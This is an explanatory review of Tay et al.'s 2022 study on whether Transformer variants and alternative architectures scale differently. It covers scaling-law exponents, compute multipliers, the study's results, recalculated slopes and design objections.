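# Tay et al. (2022), "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and whether architecture changes how models scale

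## Scaling laws, exponents and constant factors

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its predictions improve as developers make it larger and train it on more text. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind concluded that the pace of this improvement depends on the network's architecture, meaning the operations it applies and the connections between them. They trained over 100 models of about ten architectures, mostly variants of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models.

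The question matters because developers compare architectures in small, cheap trials and then spend heavily on one large run. Suppose a new architecture matches the old one's performance in a trial while using 30% less computation. If the advantage is a constant factor, the saving will still be 30% in a run ten thousand times larger. If the new architecture improves faster with scale, the saving will grow. An architecture that improves faster could be the better choice for the large run even if it did slightly worse in the trial.

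Loss is the average error in predicting text, measured in nats per token (a word or piece of a word). For each missing token, the model gives every candidate a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. A loss of 1.49 nats per token means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 23%. Parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Tay and colleagues count the FLOPs of a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to prediction, whereas later studies mostly count those of the whole training run.

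Inductive bias means the assumptions built into a model's design, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. A convolutional network, for instance, combines each token with a few neighbours, which amounts to assuming that nearby words matter most. Such an assumption can save a small model from having to learn a pattern from data, but it can also restrict a large model that has enough data to learn something better. If so, inductive bias should affect how a model scales as well as how well it performs at any one size.

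### The formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. For compute C, the usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-γ)

The term E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret E as the entropy of the data, a measure of its unpredictability, and the remaining, reducible loss as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this split as an exact identity in which E depends only on the data. Two architectures can therefore be given the same E if they train on the same text, tokenized the same way. This assumes that a large enough network could match the true probabilities exactly,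 an assumption Henighan and colleagues state for the Transformer. An architecture that could not match them would level off at a higher loss.

The constant factor A sets the height of the curve above the floor E, and the exponent γ sets how fast the reducible loss falls. With γ = 0.15, ten times more compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 100 times more compute, compared with about 67 times more if γ = 0.165. Both exponents are realistic, since Henighan and colleagues fitted compute exponents between 0.10 and 0.19 for images, video and mathematics. For language they could not estimate a floor, and the curve without one has an exponent of 0.048. Much of that difference may come from the missing floor, because a fit that treats all of the loss as reducible makes progress look slower. Exponents from fits with and without E are therefore not comparable.

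The formula also presupposes that developers spend the compute well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 Transformers and modelled loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + a·N^(-μ) + b·D^(-ν)

Training takes roughly 6·N·D FLOPs, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less data. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(ν/(μ+ν)) and D as C^(μ/(μ+ν)). Both reducible terms then fall as C^(-μν/(μ+ν)), which gives the one-variable law above with γ = μν/(μ+ν). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this formula and cites later work that reproduced the result and found it robust.

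A model is compute-optimal when its training compute is split in the best way between parameters and training tokens, and the split can matter a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, with the same compute budget. Researchers who compare architectures but give one of them a poor split may therefore attribute to the architecture a difference that the split caused.

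### The compute multiplier

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers convert them into compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more compute one architecture needs than another to reach the same loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare modified Transformers with a standard one.

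Take a baseline architecture with constant A₁ and exponent γ₁, and a variant with A₂ and γ₂, and let both have the floor E. With compute C the baseline has a reducible loss of A₁·C^(-γ₁). The variant reaches the same loss at some other compute C′, where

A₂·C′^(-γ₂) = A₁·C^(-γ₁)

The floor has cancelled. Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the variant's multiplier over the baseline:

M(C) = C/C′ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/γ₂) · C^(1 - γ₁/γ₂)

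When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier M is the same at every scale. If both exponents are 0.15 and the variant's constant is 5% lower, then M = (1/0.95)^(1/0.15), or about 1.41. A 5% cut in reducible loss is equivalent to 41% more compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Gains of this kind occur in practice. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was about 40% more compute-efficient across scales than the usual AdamW.

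If the variant's exponent is instead 0.165 and the two architectures start level, the multiplier grows as C^(1 - 0.15/0.165) = C^0.091, or about 23% for each tenfold increase in C.

| Baseline's compute, relative to the smallest run | Multiplier, constant 5% lower | Multiplier, exponent 0.165 instead of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
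| 10,000 | 1.41 | 2.31 |

The variant with the better exponent overtakes the one with the better constant after compute grows roughly 43-fold. Even if the variant with exponent 0.165 needs twice the baseline's compute in the smallest run, it catches up once compute has grown about 2,000-fold and is ahead from then on. A ranking of small models carries over to large ones if the architectures share an exponent and a floor, but otherwise it may not.

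Whenever the exponents differ, the ratio A₁/A₂ depends on the unit of compute. "A better constant" is then meaningful only at a stated budget, so Chen and colleagues divide C by a reference compute before fitting.

### The view before July 2022

Most of the evidence before the 2022 study suggested that architecture changes the constant factor but not the exponent. In *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) writes that the modern study of scaling laws arguably began with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017). The Baidu group took training sets in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and divided each into portions that roughly doubled in size, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error, then fitted a power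 law to error against the amount of data.

Hestness and colleagues compared different architectures in two of the domains they studied. For word prediction, they trained two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read text in order and carry a memory forward, and recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure. Loss fell with an exponent of about 0.066 for all of them as the training data grew from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones but improved at the same relative rate. In speech recognition, two quite different systems shared an exponent of about 0.299. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent", and concluded that researchers could search for architectures on small datasets and scale up the best one.

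These comparisons give limited support for that conclusion. The exponents describe scaling with data, not compute, and the architectures all contained recurrent layers, so the range of inductive biases was narrow. The exponents also matched a little less closely than the main text suggests. An appendix lists 0.070 for the highway networks and 0.066 for the LSTMs. Taken at face value, that gap would change the relative data requirement by a factor of about 1.4 over the tested range. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that Transformers gain more from added parameters than LSTMs do.

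Transformers entered the data comparison with Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a study of machine translation. They trained three systems of about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs: a Transformer with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, a hybrid with an LSTM as its decoder, and a Transformer with only a decoder. Since model size was fixed, they used a law that levels off when the model runs out of capacity:

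L(D) = k·(1/D + c)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, k is a constant factor, c reflects the model's limited capacity and p is the exponent. While data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than c and loss falls as D^(-p). A common exponent of 0.285 fitted all three systems well, with k at 1.969 for the encoder-decoder, 2.011 for the hybrid and 1.817 for the decoder-only model. With a shared exponent, a worse architecture needs more data by a fixed factor, (k₁/k₂)^(1/p), whatever the target loss. These values imply that the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the encoder-decoder and about 43% more than the decoder-only model, as long as data are the bottleneck.

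The same fit shows that architectures with a common exponent can still change rank as the dataset grows. The decoder-only model has the lowest k but also the highest c, 0.11 against 0.057 for the encoder-decoder. On the fitted curves, it is ahead of the encoder-decoder on small datasets but behind it beyond roughly ten million pairs, because at a fixed model size the two curves level off at different values.

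Bansal and colleagues simulated random variation of 2% in the loss, about the most they saw between repeated runs, and found that it alone gives the fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. Two architectures with exponents of 0.285 and 0.305 would therefore be hard to tell apart, yet over a thousandfold increase in data, the ratio of the data they need to reach the same loss would change by a factor of about 1.6. The method could easily detect larger changes, such as the drop in the exponent from about 0.28 to about 0.19 when the models were trained on machine-translated source sentences. They noted in a footnote that they did not know whether the finding would hold for "very different classes of architectures". They knew of the Tay study as an anonymous manuscript from 2021, and distinguished its question about model size from their own about data.

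The other precedent concerned whether new architectures help at all. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues, including Tay, rebuilt about 50 published variants in one codebase. They compared each with a 223-million-parameter Transformer, nearly always keeping either the parameter count or the FLOPs roughly equal. Most variants did not help. Gated linear units, a small change to the layers that process each token separately, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to about 1.79 without reducing speed. Two convolutional designs had higher final losses, 1.989 and 2.047. The variants that did help were mostly minor changes, had more parameters, ran more slowly, or came originally from the same codebase.

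Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which may favour the design those settings were chosen for. They tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. After 25 attempts at tuning, its loss partway through training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard Transformer's 2.182. The conclusion held, but the gain from tuning was more than twice the gain from the best gated unit, so the exact order of the variants is less reliable than the general finding.

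That general finding held up in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 newer modifications on a set of language tasks. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two beat the baseline by a margin that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of modifications tested, and one of them failed to train stably at 3 billion. The nine modifications that completed training at 3 billion had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, though the order among the better ones changed.

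Narang and colleagues based their comparison on a single model size. This gives only one point on each architecture's curve, which infinitely many pairs of A and γ fit, so the experiment could not separate a better constant from a better exponent. Tay and colleagues used the same approach, the same codebase and several of the same variants, but tested a range of model sizes.

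## The 2022 experiment and its results

Tay et al. mention ten architectures in their abstract, but their main results cover twelve, including the baseline vanilla Transformer.

### The architectures

The baseline closely follows T5, the "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer" of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Its encoder and decoder represent each token as a vector and revise that vector in every layer. Self-attention scores every pair of tokens, a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each token receives a weighted average of information from the others. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. At the end of the decoder, another softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability.

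Gated linear units (GLU) change the feed-forward network. In the version the study uses, from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the network computes two linear transformations of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two element by element, so that one acts as a gate on the other. Mixture of softmaxes (MoS), from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), changes only the output layer, replacing its single softmax with a weighted mixture of several. Tay and colleagues chose these two because they had done well in Narang and colleagues' comparison.

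The Evolved Transformer combines convolutions with attention. An automated search that imitated evolution produced it, and according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), the search began from the standard Transformer.

Three designs change how the network uses its parameters. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reused a single layer because they wanted an inductive bias towards iterative computation, which they thought the standard design lacked. They reported better results than the standard Transformer on translation and several algorithmic tasks. *ALBERT* (2019) also shares parameters across layers, and splits the table of token vectors into two smaller ones. In the 2022 study, the encoder and decoder share parameters too, so the Large ALBERT has 34 million parameters, compared with 738 million for the Large vanilla model. The Switch Transformer has many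 parameters but uses only a few for each token, because its layers contain many parallel feed-forward networks, or experts, and send each token to one of them. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and Zoph (2021) reported pretraining up to seven times faster than T5 with the same computational resources.

The other designs reduce the computation that attention requires or do without attention. Dai, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Funnel-Transformer*, kept attention but gradually shortened the sequence of vectors it works on, and used the saved computation for a deeper or wider model. Standard attention scores every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. The Performer, from *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020), approximates softmax attention with computation that grows only in proportion to the length. Tay and colleagues used a simpler variant that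 replaces the softmax approximation with the function ReLU.

Lightweight convolutions, from *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019), replace attention with a weighted average over a fixed window of neighbouring tokens, using the same weights at every position. Dynamic convolutions compute new weights at each position. *MLP-Mixer* (2021), a design for images, uses one set of small feed-forward networks to mix information across positions and another to mix it across the components of each vector, without attention or conventional convolutions.

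Tay and colleagues used the Funnel and Mixer designs only in the encoder and kept a vanilla decoder. They did this for Mixer because nobody had used it to generate text token by token.

### Training and sizes

Tay and colleagues trained every model for 2^19 (about 524,000) steps on the English part of C4, a large collection of cleaned web text assembled by the T5 project. All the models used the same 32,000-subword vocabulary and the Adafactor optimizer. The training task was span corruption, in which the model fills in missing stretches of a text. They say they chose this task because some of the architectures do not support the more common one of predicting text from left to right. Large and small models were trained on the same number of tokens, which made the study manageable but departs from compute-optimal training.

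Tay and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for 100,000 steps on a mixture of 17 tasks from GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE are collections of English language-understanding tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about short passages. Upstream performance is the loss on pretraining text, and downstream performance is the scores on these tasks after fine-tuning. The paper's losses appear with a minus sign, as "negative log-perplexity", so its -1.49 is a loss of 1.49.

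The vanilla Transformer came in five main sizes: Tiny (16 million parameters), Small (60 million), Base (223 million), Large (738 million) and XL (2.9 billion). One forward pass took 1.21 trillion FLOPs at Tiny and 63.8 trillion at XL, about 53 times as many. Each step up to Large made the model both deeper and wider. XL had the same number of layers as Large, 24 in the encoder and 24 in the decoder, and its extra parameters came from feed-forward networks four times as wide and from larger attention layers.

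Most variants followed the same pattern, but those that share parameters could not. Tay and colleagues first tried to enlarge the Universal Transformer by repeating its layer more often, which raised the FLOPs without improving the results. They then widened its feed-forward network to 32,768 units at the Large size, but the model still had only 283 million parameters. They did not build an XL version of it or of ALBERT, which would have needed an enormous number of FLOPs to reach 3 billion parameters. At the other extreme, the largest Switch model had 29.6 billion parameters.

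### How fast each architecture improved

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and used its slope, α, to measure how well the architecture scales. A higher α means faster improvement as FLOPs increase. This slope is a different quantity from the exponent γ of a scaling law. They give no slopes for dynamic convolutions.

| Architecture | α, loss against FLOPs | α, downstream accuracy against FLOPs |
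|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| MoS | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | -0.03 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | -0.12 |

The vanilla Transformer has the highest slope in both columns, which is why Tay and colleagues claim it scales best. GLU and MoS, which leave most of the network unchanged, have fairly similar slopes. Lightweight convolutions, Mixer and Performer, which remove or replace softmax attention, have much lower slopes. Between Base and Large, for example, the vanilla model's loss fell by about 8% and Performer's by about 3%, although FLOPs roughly tripled for both. Tay and colleagues concluded that small changes to the Transformer preserve its scaling behaviour, while changes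 to its inductive bias alter it considerably.

A model with a high slope can still have a high loss. MoS has a lower loss than the vanilla model at every size, from 2.37 against 2.47 at Tiny to 1.45 against 1.49 at XL. Its slope is lower than the vanilla model's because its lead shrinks and because its XL version uses 112 trillion FLOPs, far more than the vanilla XL. The Universal Transformer improves quickly with size, but it starts from a high loss of 2.73 at Tiny. At Base, its loss is still higher than the vanilla model's (1.91 against 1.75), though it uses nearly twice the FLOPs. When size is measured in parameters rather than FLOPs, its slope is 0.56, higher than the vanilla Transformer's 0.47.

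The low slope for Switch also calls for some caution, because Tay and colleagues say they scaled its largest model badly. ALBERT's result is harder to dismiss. Its Large version uses almost as many FLOPs as the vanilla Large, yet its loss of 2.20 is higher than that of the vanilla Small, which uses about a ninth as many. Tay and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters between encoder and decoder may partly explain this.

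ALBERT and Mixer both have negative downstream slopes, but only ALBERT clearly deteriorated as it grew. Its SQuAD score fell from 77.1 at Small to 64.3 at Base and 27.3 at Large. Mixer's scores showed little trend. Between Small and XL, it lost eight points on GLUE and gained seven on SQuAD, while its SuperGLUE score dropped to 47.8 at Large before recovering to 58.9.

### Changes of ranking

The study's other main finding is that the best architecture can change with model size. Two comparisons with the vanilla Transformer illustrate this, one on SuperGLUE scores, where higher is better, and one on loss, where lower is better.

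| Size | SuperGLUE, vanilla | SuperGLUE, Evolved | Loss, vanilla | Loss, lightweight convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 2.02 | 2.10 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 1.49 | 1.75 |

The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and clearly behind at Base and XL. Tay and colleagues use it as their main example of a reversal, but the early lead is weakly supported. The lead is less than one point, and on SQuAD the Evolved Transformer trails by 4.0 points at Tiny and 1.7 at Small. The later deficit is better supported, since from Base upwards it is behind on all three sets of tasks and on loss.

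Lightweight convolutions are a better example of how small trials can mislead. At Tiny, they nearly match the vanilla model's loss with almost the same number of FLOPs. The gap in loss grows from 0.03 to 0.26 as the models get larger, and the step from Large to XL, which triples the number of parameters, lowers the convolutional model's loss by only 0.01. A developer who looked only at the Tiny models' loss would have expected the two architectures to be about equally good. Downstream scores could have alerted the developer to the difference, because even at Tiny the convolutional model scored 49.5 on SQuAD and the vanilla model scored 73.6.

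The vanilla Transformer does not have the highest SuperGLUE score at any of the five sizes. Switch leads at Tiny and Small, GLU at Base, MoS at Large and GLU again at XL. These comparisons match models by size label, and a Tiny Switch model uses more than twice the FLOPs of a Tiny vanilla one, so part of its lead comes from extra compute. At Base, the top four architectures are within 0.6 points of one another. The changes in which architecture leads are therefore weaker evidence than the steady decline of the convolutions. Still, an architecture can have the best slope across the whole range without being the best choice at any particular size.

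### Loss and downstream performance

Models with the same loss could differ greatly on the tasks. Three of the models ended pretraining with a loss of 1.61:

| Model | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Large | 738 million | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel XL | 2.9 billion | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 2.9 billion | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

Funnel XL is about ten points behind the vanilla Large on SuperGLUE, and Mixer XL is about nineteen behind. On GLUE and SQuAD, Mixer XL scores below the vanilla Tiny, which has a loss of 2.47 and roughly 1/180 as many parameters. Lightweight convolutions show the same pattern. Their XL version has the same loss as the vanilla Base, 1.75, but scores 64.1 on SuperGLUE, compared with 74.0 for the Base.

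Tay and colleagues offer an explanation for the convolutions' results on SuperGLUE, whose tasks often require the encoder to relate two pieces of text in one input, such as a question and a passage. Attention can link any two positions directly, whereas a convolution covers only a fixed window. Funnel and Mixer may have a related problem. Both had altered encoders and vanilla decoders, and the decoder could account for much of the models' ability to fill in missing words while contributing less to tasks that depend on comparing parts of the input. The study did not test this, which would require a version with the decoder changed as well.

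A gap of this kind also appears in newer models with a different setup. Zhao and colleagues tested decoder-only Transformers with 1.2 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When they replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. SSMax, a softmax with a learned scale, raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. A change to the connections between layers also lowered accuracy by 6 points, but it raised the loss by 13%, so the drop in accuracy could be anticipated from the loss. Zhao and colleagues concluded that loss is a poor guide mainly for changes to attention. They describe their gap as several times larger than the one in the 2022 study. That is hard to reconcile with Mixer's 19-point gap at equal loss, though the tasks differ and the comparison is loose.

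The relation between loss and task performance also varied with scale. Tay and colleagues fitted a slope for downstream against upstream performance. Switch had the highest slope, 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the vanilla Transformer, 0.24 for Performer and -0.02 for Mixer. Further reductions in Mixer's loss therefore brought no overall improvement on the tasks.

### Depth and width

The five main sizes change several dimensions at once, so Tay and colleagues also varied depth and width separately. For depth, they trained vanilla, MoS, Evolved and lightweight-convolution models with 2 to 36 layers, and up to 48 for the vanilla model. For width, they enlarged the feed-forward networks to as many as 12,000 units. They list the same four architectures for the width test, but plot results only for the vanilla, Evolved and lightweight-convolution models.

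The architectures had different losses, but their losses followed similar trends as the models became deeper or wider. This fits poorly with the study's headline claim, because curves of similar shape at different heights look more like a difference in the constant factor than in the exponent. The evidence is limited either way, because Tay and colleagues compared the trends by looking at the plots. The width test also covers only about a threefold range of FLOPs and leaves out Performer, Mixer and ALBERT, whose slopes over the main sizes were among the furthest from the vanilla Transformer's.

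Depth affected performance on downstream tasks much more than width did. Added depth helped most of the architectures about equally, with lightweight convolutions the exception, and the Evolved Transformer gained slightly more than the others from added width. A comparison can therefore depend on how researchers enlarge the models as well as on the architectures themselves.

### The advice and Tay's later view

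Tay and colleagues advised caution about risking an expensive training run on an architecture that drastically changes the attention mechanism. They thought this risk might explain why most leading language models of the time had stayed close to the vanilla Transformer. They considered a design that works well at small scale good enough for people who do not need billions of parameters.

The July 2022 version names Mixers and Performers as "generally high risk options". The version published in the Findings of EMNLP in December 2023 keeps the advice but drops the names. In a new limitations section, Tay and colleagues write that they sampled a few designs from each family and that their findings may not hold within a family such as efficient Transformers. Better settings might also make some of the failed models work at larger sizes. The narrower wording fits the evidence, since the study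 tested one simplified kind of Performer and a Mixer with a vanilla decoder. The results hardly changed. One correction changed the parameter count of the Tiny model with dynamic convolutions from 2.3 billion to 22 million.

In *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, a blog post written after the study first appeared, Tay argues against the view that only scale matters. He accepts that many modifications of the Transformer fail to scale, and cites the study as evidence, but he holds that the right inductive bias can change scaling a great deal. His main example is U-PaLM, which he and his colleagues made by training PaLM further, using about 0.1% extra compute. PaLM is a Google language model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The further training added span corruption and let the model attend to part of the text in both directions. On some difficult tasks, the 8-billion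 or 62-billion version of U-PaLM matched the original 540-billion PaLM.

U-PaLM is an example of a new training task more than a new architecture. Tay uses "inductive bias" for almost anything researchers do to make a model perform much better, and he is willing to include prompting methods. His example therefore supports the claim that something other than compute can change how models improve, but it provides little evidence about the architectures in the 2022 study.

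Tay also points out in the post that a small trial can lead researchers to discard an idea that makes no difference in small models but would have helped large ones. He considers a tournament in which researchers test every idea in models with 100 million parameters, then 1 billion and 10 billion, and drop the weakest after each round. He thinks this could be far too expensive, and it would still eliminate ideas that only start to help at the larger sizes.

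## What the experiment's design and numbers can show

Tay and colleagues base their claim that the vanilla Transformer scales best on α, which they describe only as the slope of a line fitted to each architecture's results. They do not say how they transformed the axes or which models they included in each fit, and their fits include no term for irreducible loss. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and listed this study among six that do not seem to fit a power law, though they may show a line of best fit obtained through "unspecified methods".

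### Recalculating the slopes

The study's main table lists the loss and FLOPs of 54 models, which allows a partial check of the published slopes. For the vanilla Transformer, fitting a straight line to loss against the base-10 logarithm of FLOPs gives a slope of 0.54, which matches the published value. This means loss falls by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in FLOPs. For most of the other architectures, the same calculation gives a different slope from the published one.

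| Architecture | Sizes in the main table | Published α | Recalculated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Tiny to Large | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Funnel | Tiny to XL | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Vanilla Transformer | Tiny to XL | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GLU | Tiny to XL | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Evolved | Tiny to XL | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Performer | Tiny to Large | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| MoS | Tiny to XL | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MLP-Mixer | Small to XL | 0.32 | 0.46 |
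| Lightweight convolutions | Tiny to XL | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Switch | Tiny to XL | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT | Small to Large | 0.08 | 0.17 |

On these figures, the Universal and Funnel designs improve faster than the vanilla Transformer, and Performer comes close to vanilla, although its published slope is less than half of vanilla's. Tay and colleagues may have fitted more models, since the main table includes only about half of those they trained, or they may have transformed the axes differently. Even the exact match for vanilla could be a coincidence, since the same method gives vanilla a slope of 0.42 for loss against parameters, while the published figure is 0.47.

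The downstream slopes are harder still to interpret. Vanilla's SuperGLUE accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points (0.14 as a fraction) for each tenfold increase in FLOPs, and its GLUE and SQuAD scores rise more slowly, yet its published slope is 0.28. Mixer's published slope for accuracy against parameters is probably a misprint, because it is 0.65, far above vanilla's 0.24, although Mixer's scores show little trend with size.

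### Whether the vanilla Transformer scales best

A straight line describes these results poorly, because loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The vanilla Transformer's loss falls by 0.93 per tenfold increase in FLOPs between Tiny and Small, but by 0.29 between Base and Large. An architecture's fitted slope therefore depends on which model sizes the fit includes, and a fit without a Tiny model leaves out the steepest part of the curve.

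This matters for MLP-Mixer, which has no Tiny model in the main table. Over the same four sizes, from Small to XL, the vanilla Transformer's slope is 0.41 and Mixer's is 0.46. Mixer's loss is higher by 0.13, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.12. Its downstream results are still poor, but there is little sign that the gap in loss widens as the models grow.

Switch's slope depends heavily on a single model. Its XL version has a higher loss than its Large version (1.62 against 1.56), despite using nearly twice the FLOPs. Tay and colleagues gave the XL model twice as many layers and four times as many experts but kept its token vectors as narrow as the Base model's, and they discount the result. Without it, Switch's recalculated slope rises from 0.36 to 0.50. Vanilla's slope without its XL model is 0.59, but that includes the steep step up from Tiny, which uses less compute than any Switch model (the smallest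 uses 3.25 trillion FLOPs). From Small to Large, roughly the range of the four remaining Switch models, vanilla's slope is 0.42.

GLU, for example, has a lower slope than vanilla because it started better, even though vanilla is never ahead. At nearly the same FLOPs, GLU's loss is lower by 0.12 at Tiny, 0.05 at Small, 0.04 at Base and 0.05 at Large, and the two are equal at XL. Part of GLU's early lead may come from its size, since its Tiny model has 26 million parameters and vanilla's has 16 million. The gap hardly changed between Small and Large, so although the slopes might suggest that GLU's advantage fades with scale, the only evidence of this at larger sizes is one pair of XL models.

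The comparison with MoS depends on a FLOP count that looks odd. From Small to Large, MoS and vanilla models of the same size differ in FLOPs by at most 2%. At XL, where both have 2.9 billion parameters, MoS uses 112 trillion FLOPs and vanilla uses 63.8 trillion. Yet the two XL models train at almost the same speed, 1.2 and 1.3 steps per second respectively, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% difference in computation. If the vanilla XL also used 112 trillion FLOPs, the vanilla slope would fall from 0.54 to 0.48, compared with 0.46 for MoS.

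Starting from a high loss at small sizes partly explains both the Universal Transformer's higher recalculated slope and vanilla's advantage in slope over GLU. The published slopes against FLOPs rank vanilla first for both loss and downstream accuracy, but the losses in the main table give little support to the claim that vanilla scales best.

The evidence that some architectures scale worse than the vanilla Transformer is stronger. As the models grow, the gap in loss from vanilla widens for lightweight convolutions, Performer (from 0.41 to 0.55) and ALBERT (from 0.34 to 0.59). If two architectures differed only by a constant factor, the gap between them would shrink as the reducible loss fell, so a widening gap must have another explanation, such as a lower exponent or a higher floor.

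### What the floor does to the exponent

Estimating the exponent γ requires a value for the irreducible loss E. One subtracts E from each loss and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of FLOPs. The steepness of that line is γ. For the vanilla Transformer's five models, the estimate of γ depends almost entirely on the value used for E.

| Assumed floor E | Exponent γ | Largest error in predicted loss |
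|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

Loss floors of 1.0 and 1.2 both fit reasonably well, but a floor of 1.2 gives an exponent a third larger. Five losses reported to two decimal places are not enough to determine which floor is right.

Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. With a shared floor of 1.0, Performer's exponent is 0.14 and vanilla's over the same four sizes is 0.26, so Performer scales much worse. If Performer has a separate floor of 2.0, its exponent is 0.51, and the curve fits its four losses slightly better. With the shared floor, more compute would keep improving Performer slowly, whereas with the higher floor Performer would quickly approach its limit and then stop improving. Performer is a poor choice for a large model in either case, but its architecture has lowered the exponent only if the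 floor is shared.

### Objections to the design

The expanded version of the paper, published at EMNLP in 2023, answers several possible objections to the design, including one about the fixed number of training tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the number of tokens per parameter falls about 180-fold from the Tiny to the XL vanilla model. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the compute-optimal ratio stays roughly constant as compute grows, so most of the models must be far from that ratio.

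When D is fixed, the data term b·D^(-ν) in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is constant, so the loss curve levels off at E + b·D^(-ν) instead of at E. An architecture that learns less from each token levels off at a higher loss. Part of the widening gap for convolutions or Performer could therefore come from how well they use data, and a compute-optimal experiment might find a different gap. The exponents above are also not comparable with those from compute-optimal training.

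Tay and colleagues reply that they followed the T5 project in fixing the number of tokens. They also expect the amount of pretraining text to matter less than it did for Hoffmann and colleagues, because they fine-tuned their models until convergence. That may be a fair defence of the downstream scores, but it does not apply to the slopes for loss, which they measured before fine-tuning.

A second objection is that the study covers only encoder-decoder models, while most large language models have only a decoder. There are good reasons for this choice. Some of the architectures do not support left-to-right prediction, and Tay and colleagues also argue that fine-tuned tasks are fairer to designs that cannot learn from examples in a prompt. Still, the ranking might not hold for decoder-only models. The translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues give some reassurance, since an encoder-decoder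 and a decoder-only Transformer had the same scaling exponent, but those experiments concerned scaling with data.

Tay and colleagues concede their limited tuning more openly than any other objection, although they write that they scaled each model "to the best of our ability". They trained all the architectures with the same optimizer and the same type of learning-rate schedule, in a setup taken largely from T5, which may favour the vanilla Transformer as the design closest to T5. They maintain that their main findings, that models scale differently and need testing, will remain relevant. That conclusion holds despite the limited tuning, but the ranking of architectures may not, since Zixi Chen and colleagues later found a case in which a borrowed training recipe hid an improvement in the exponent.

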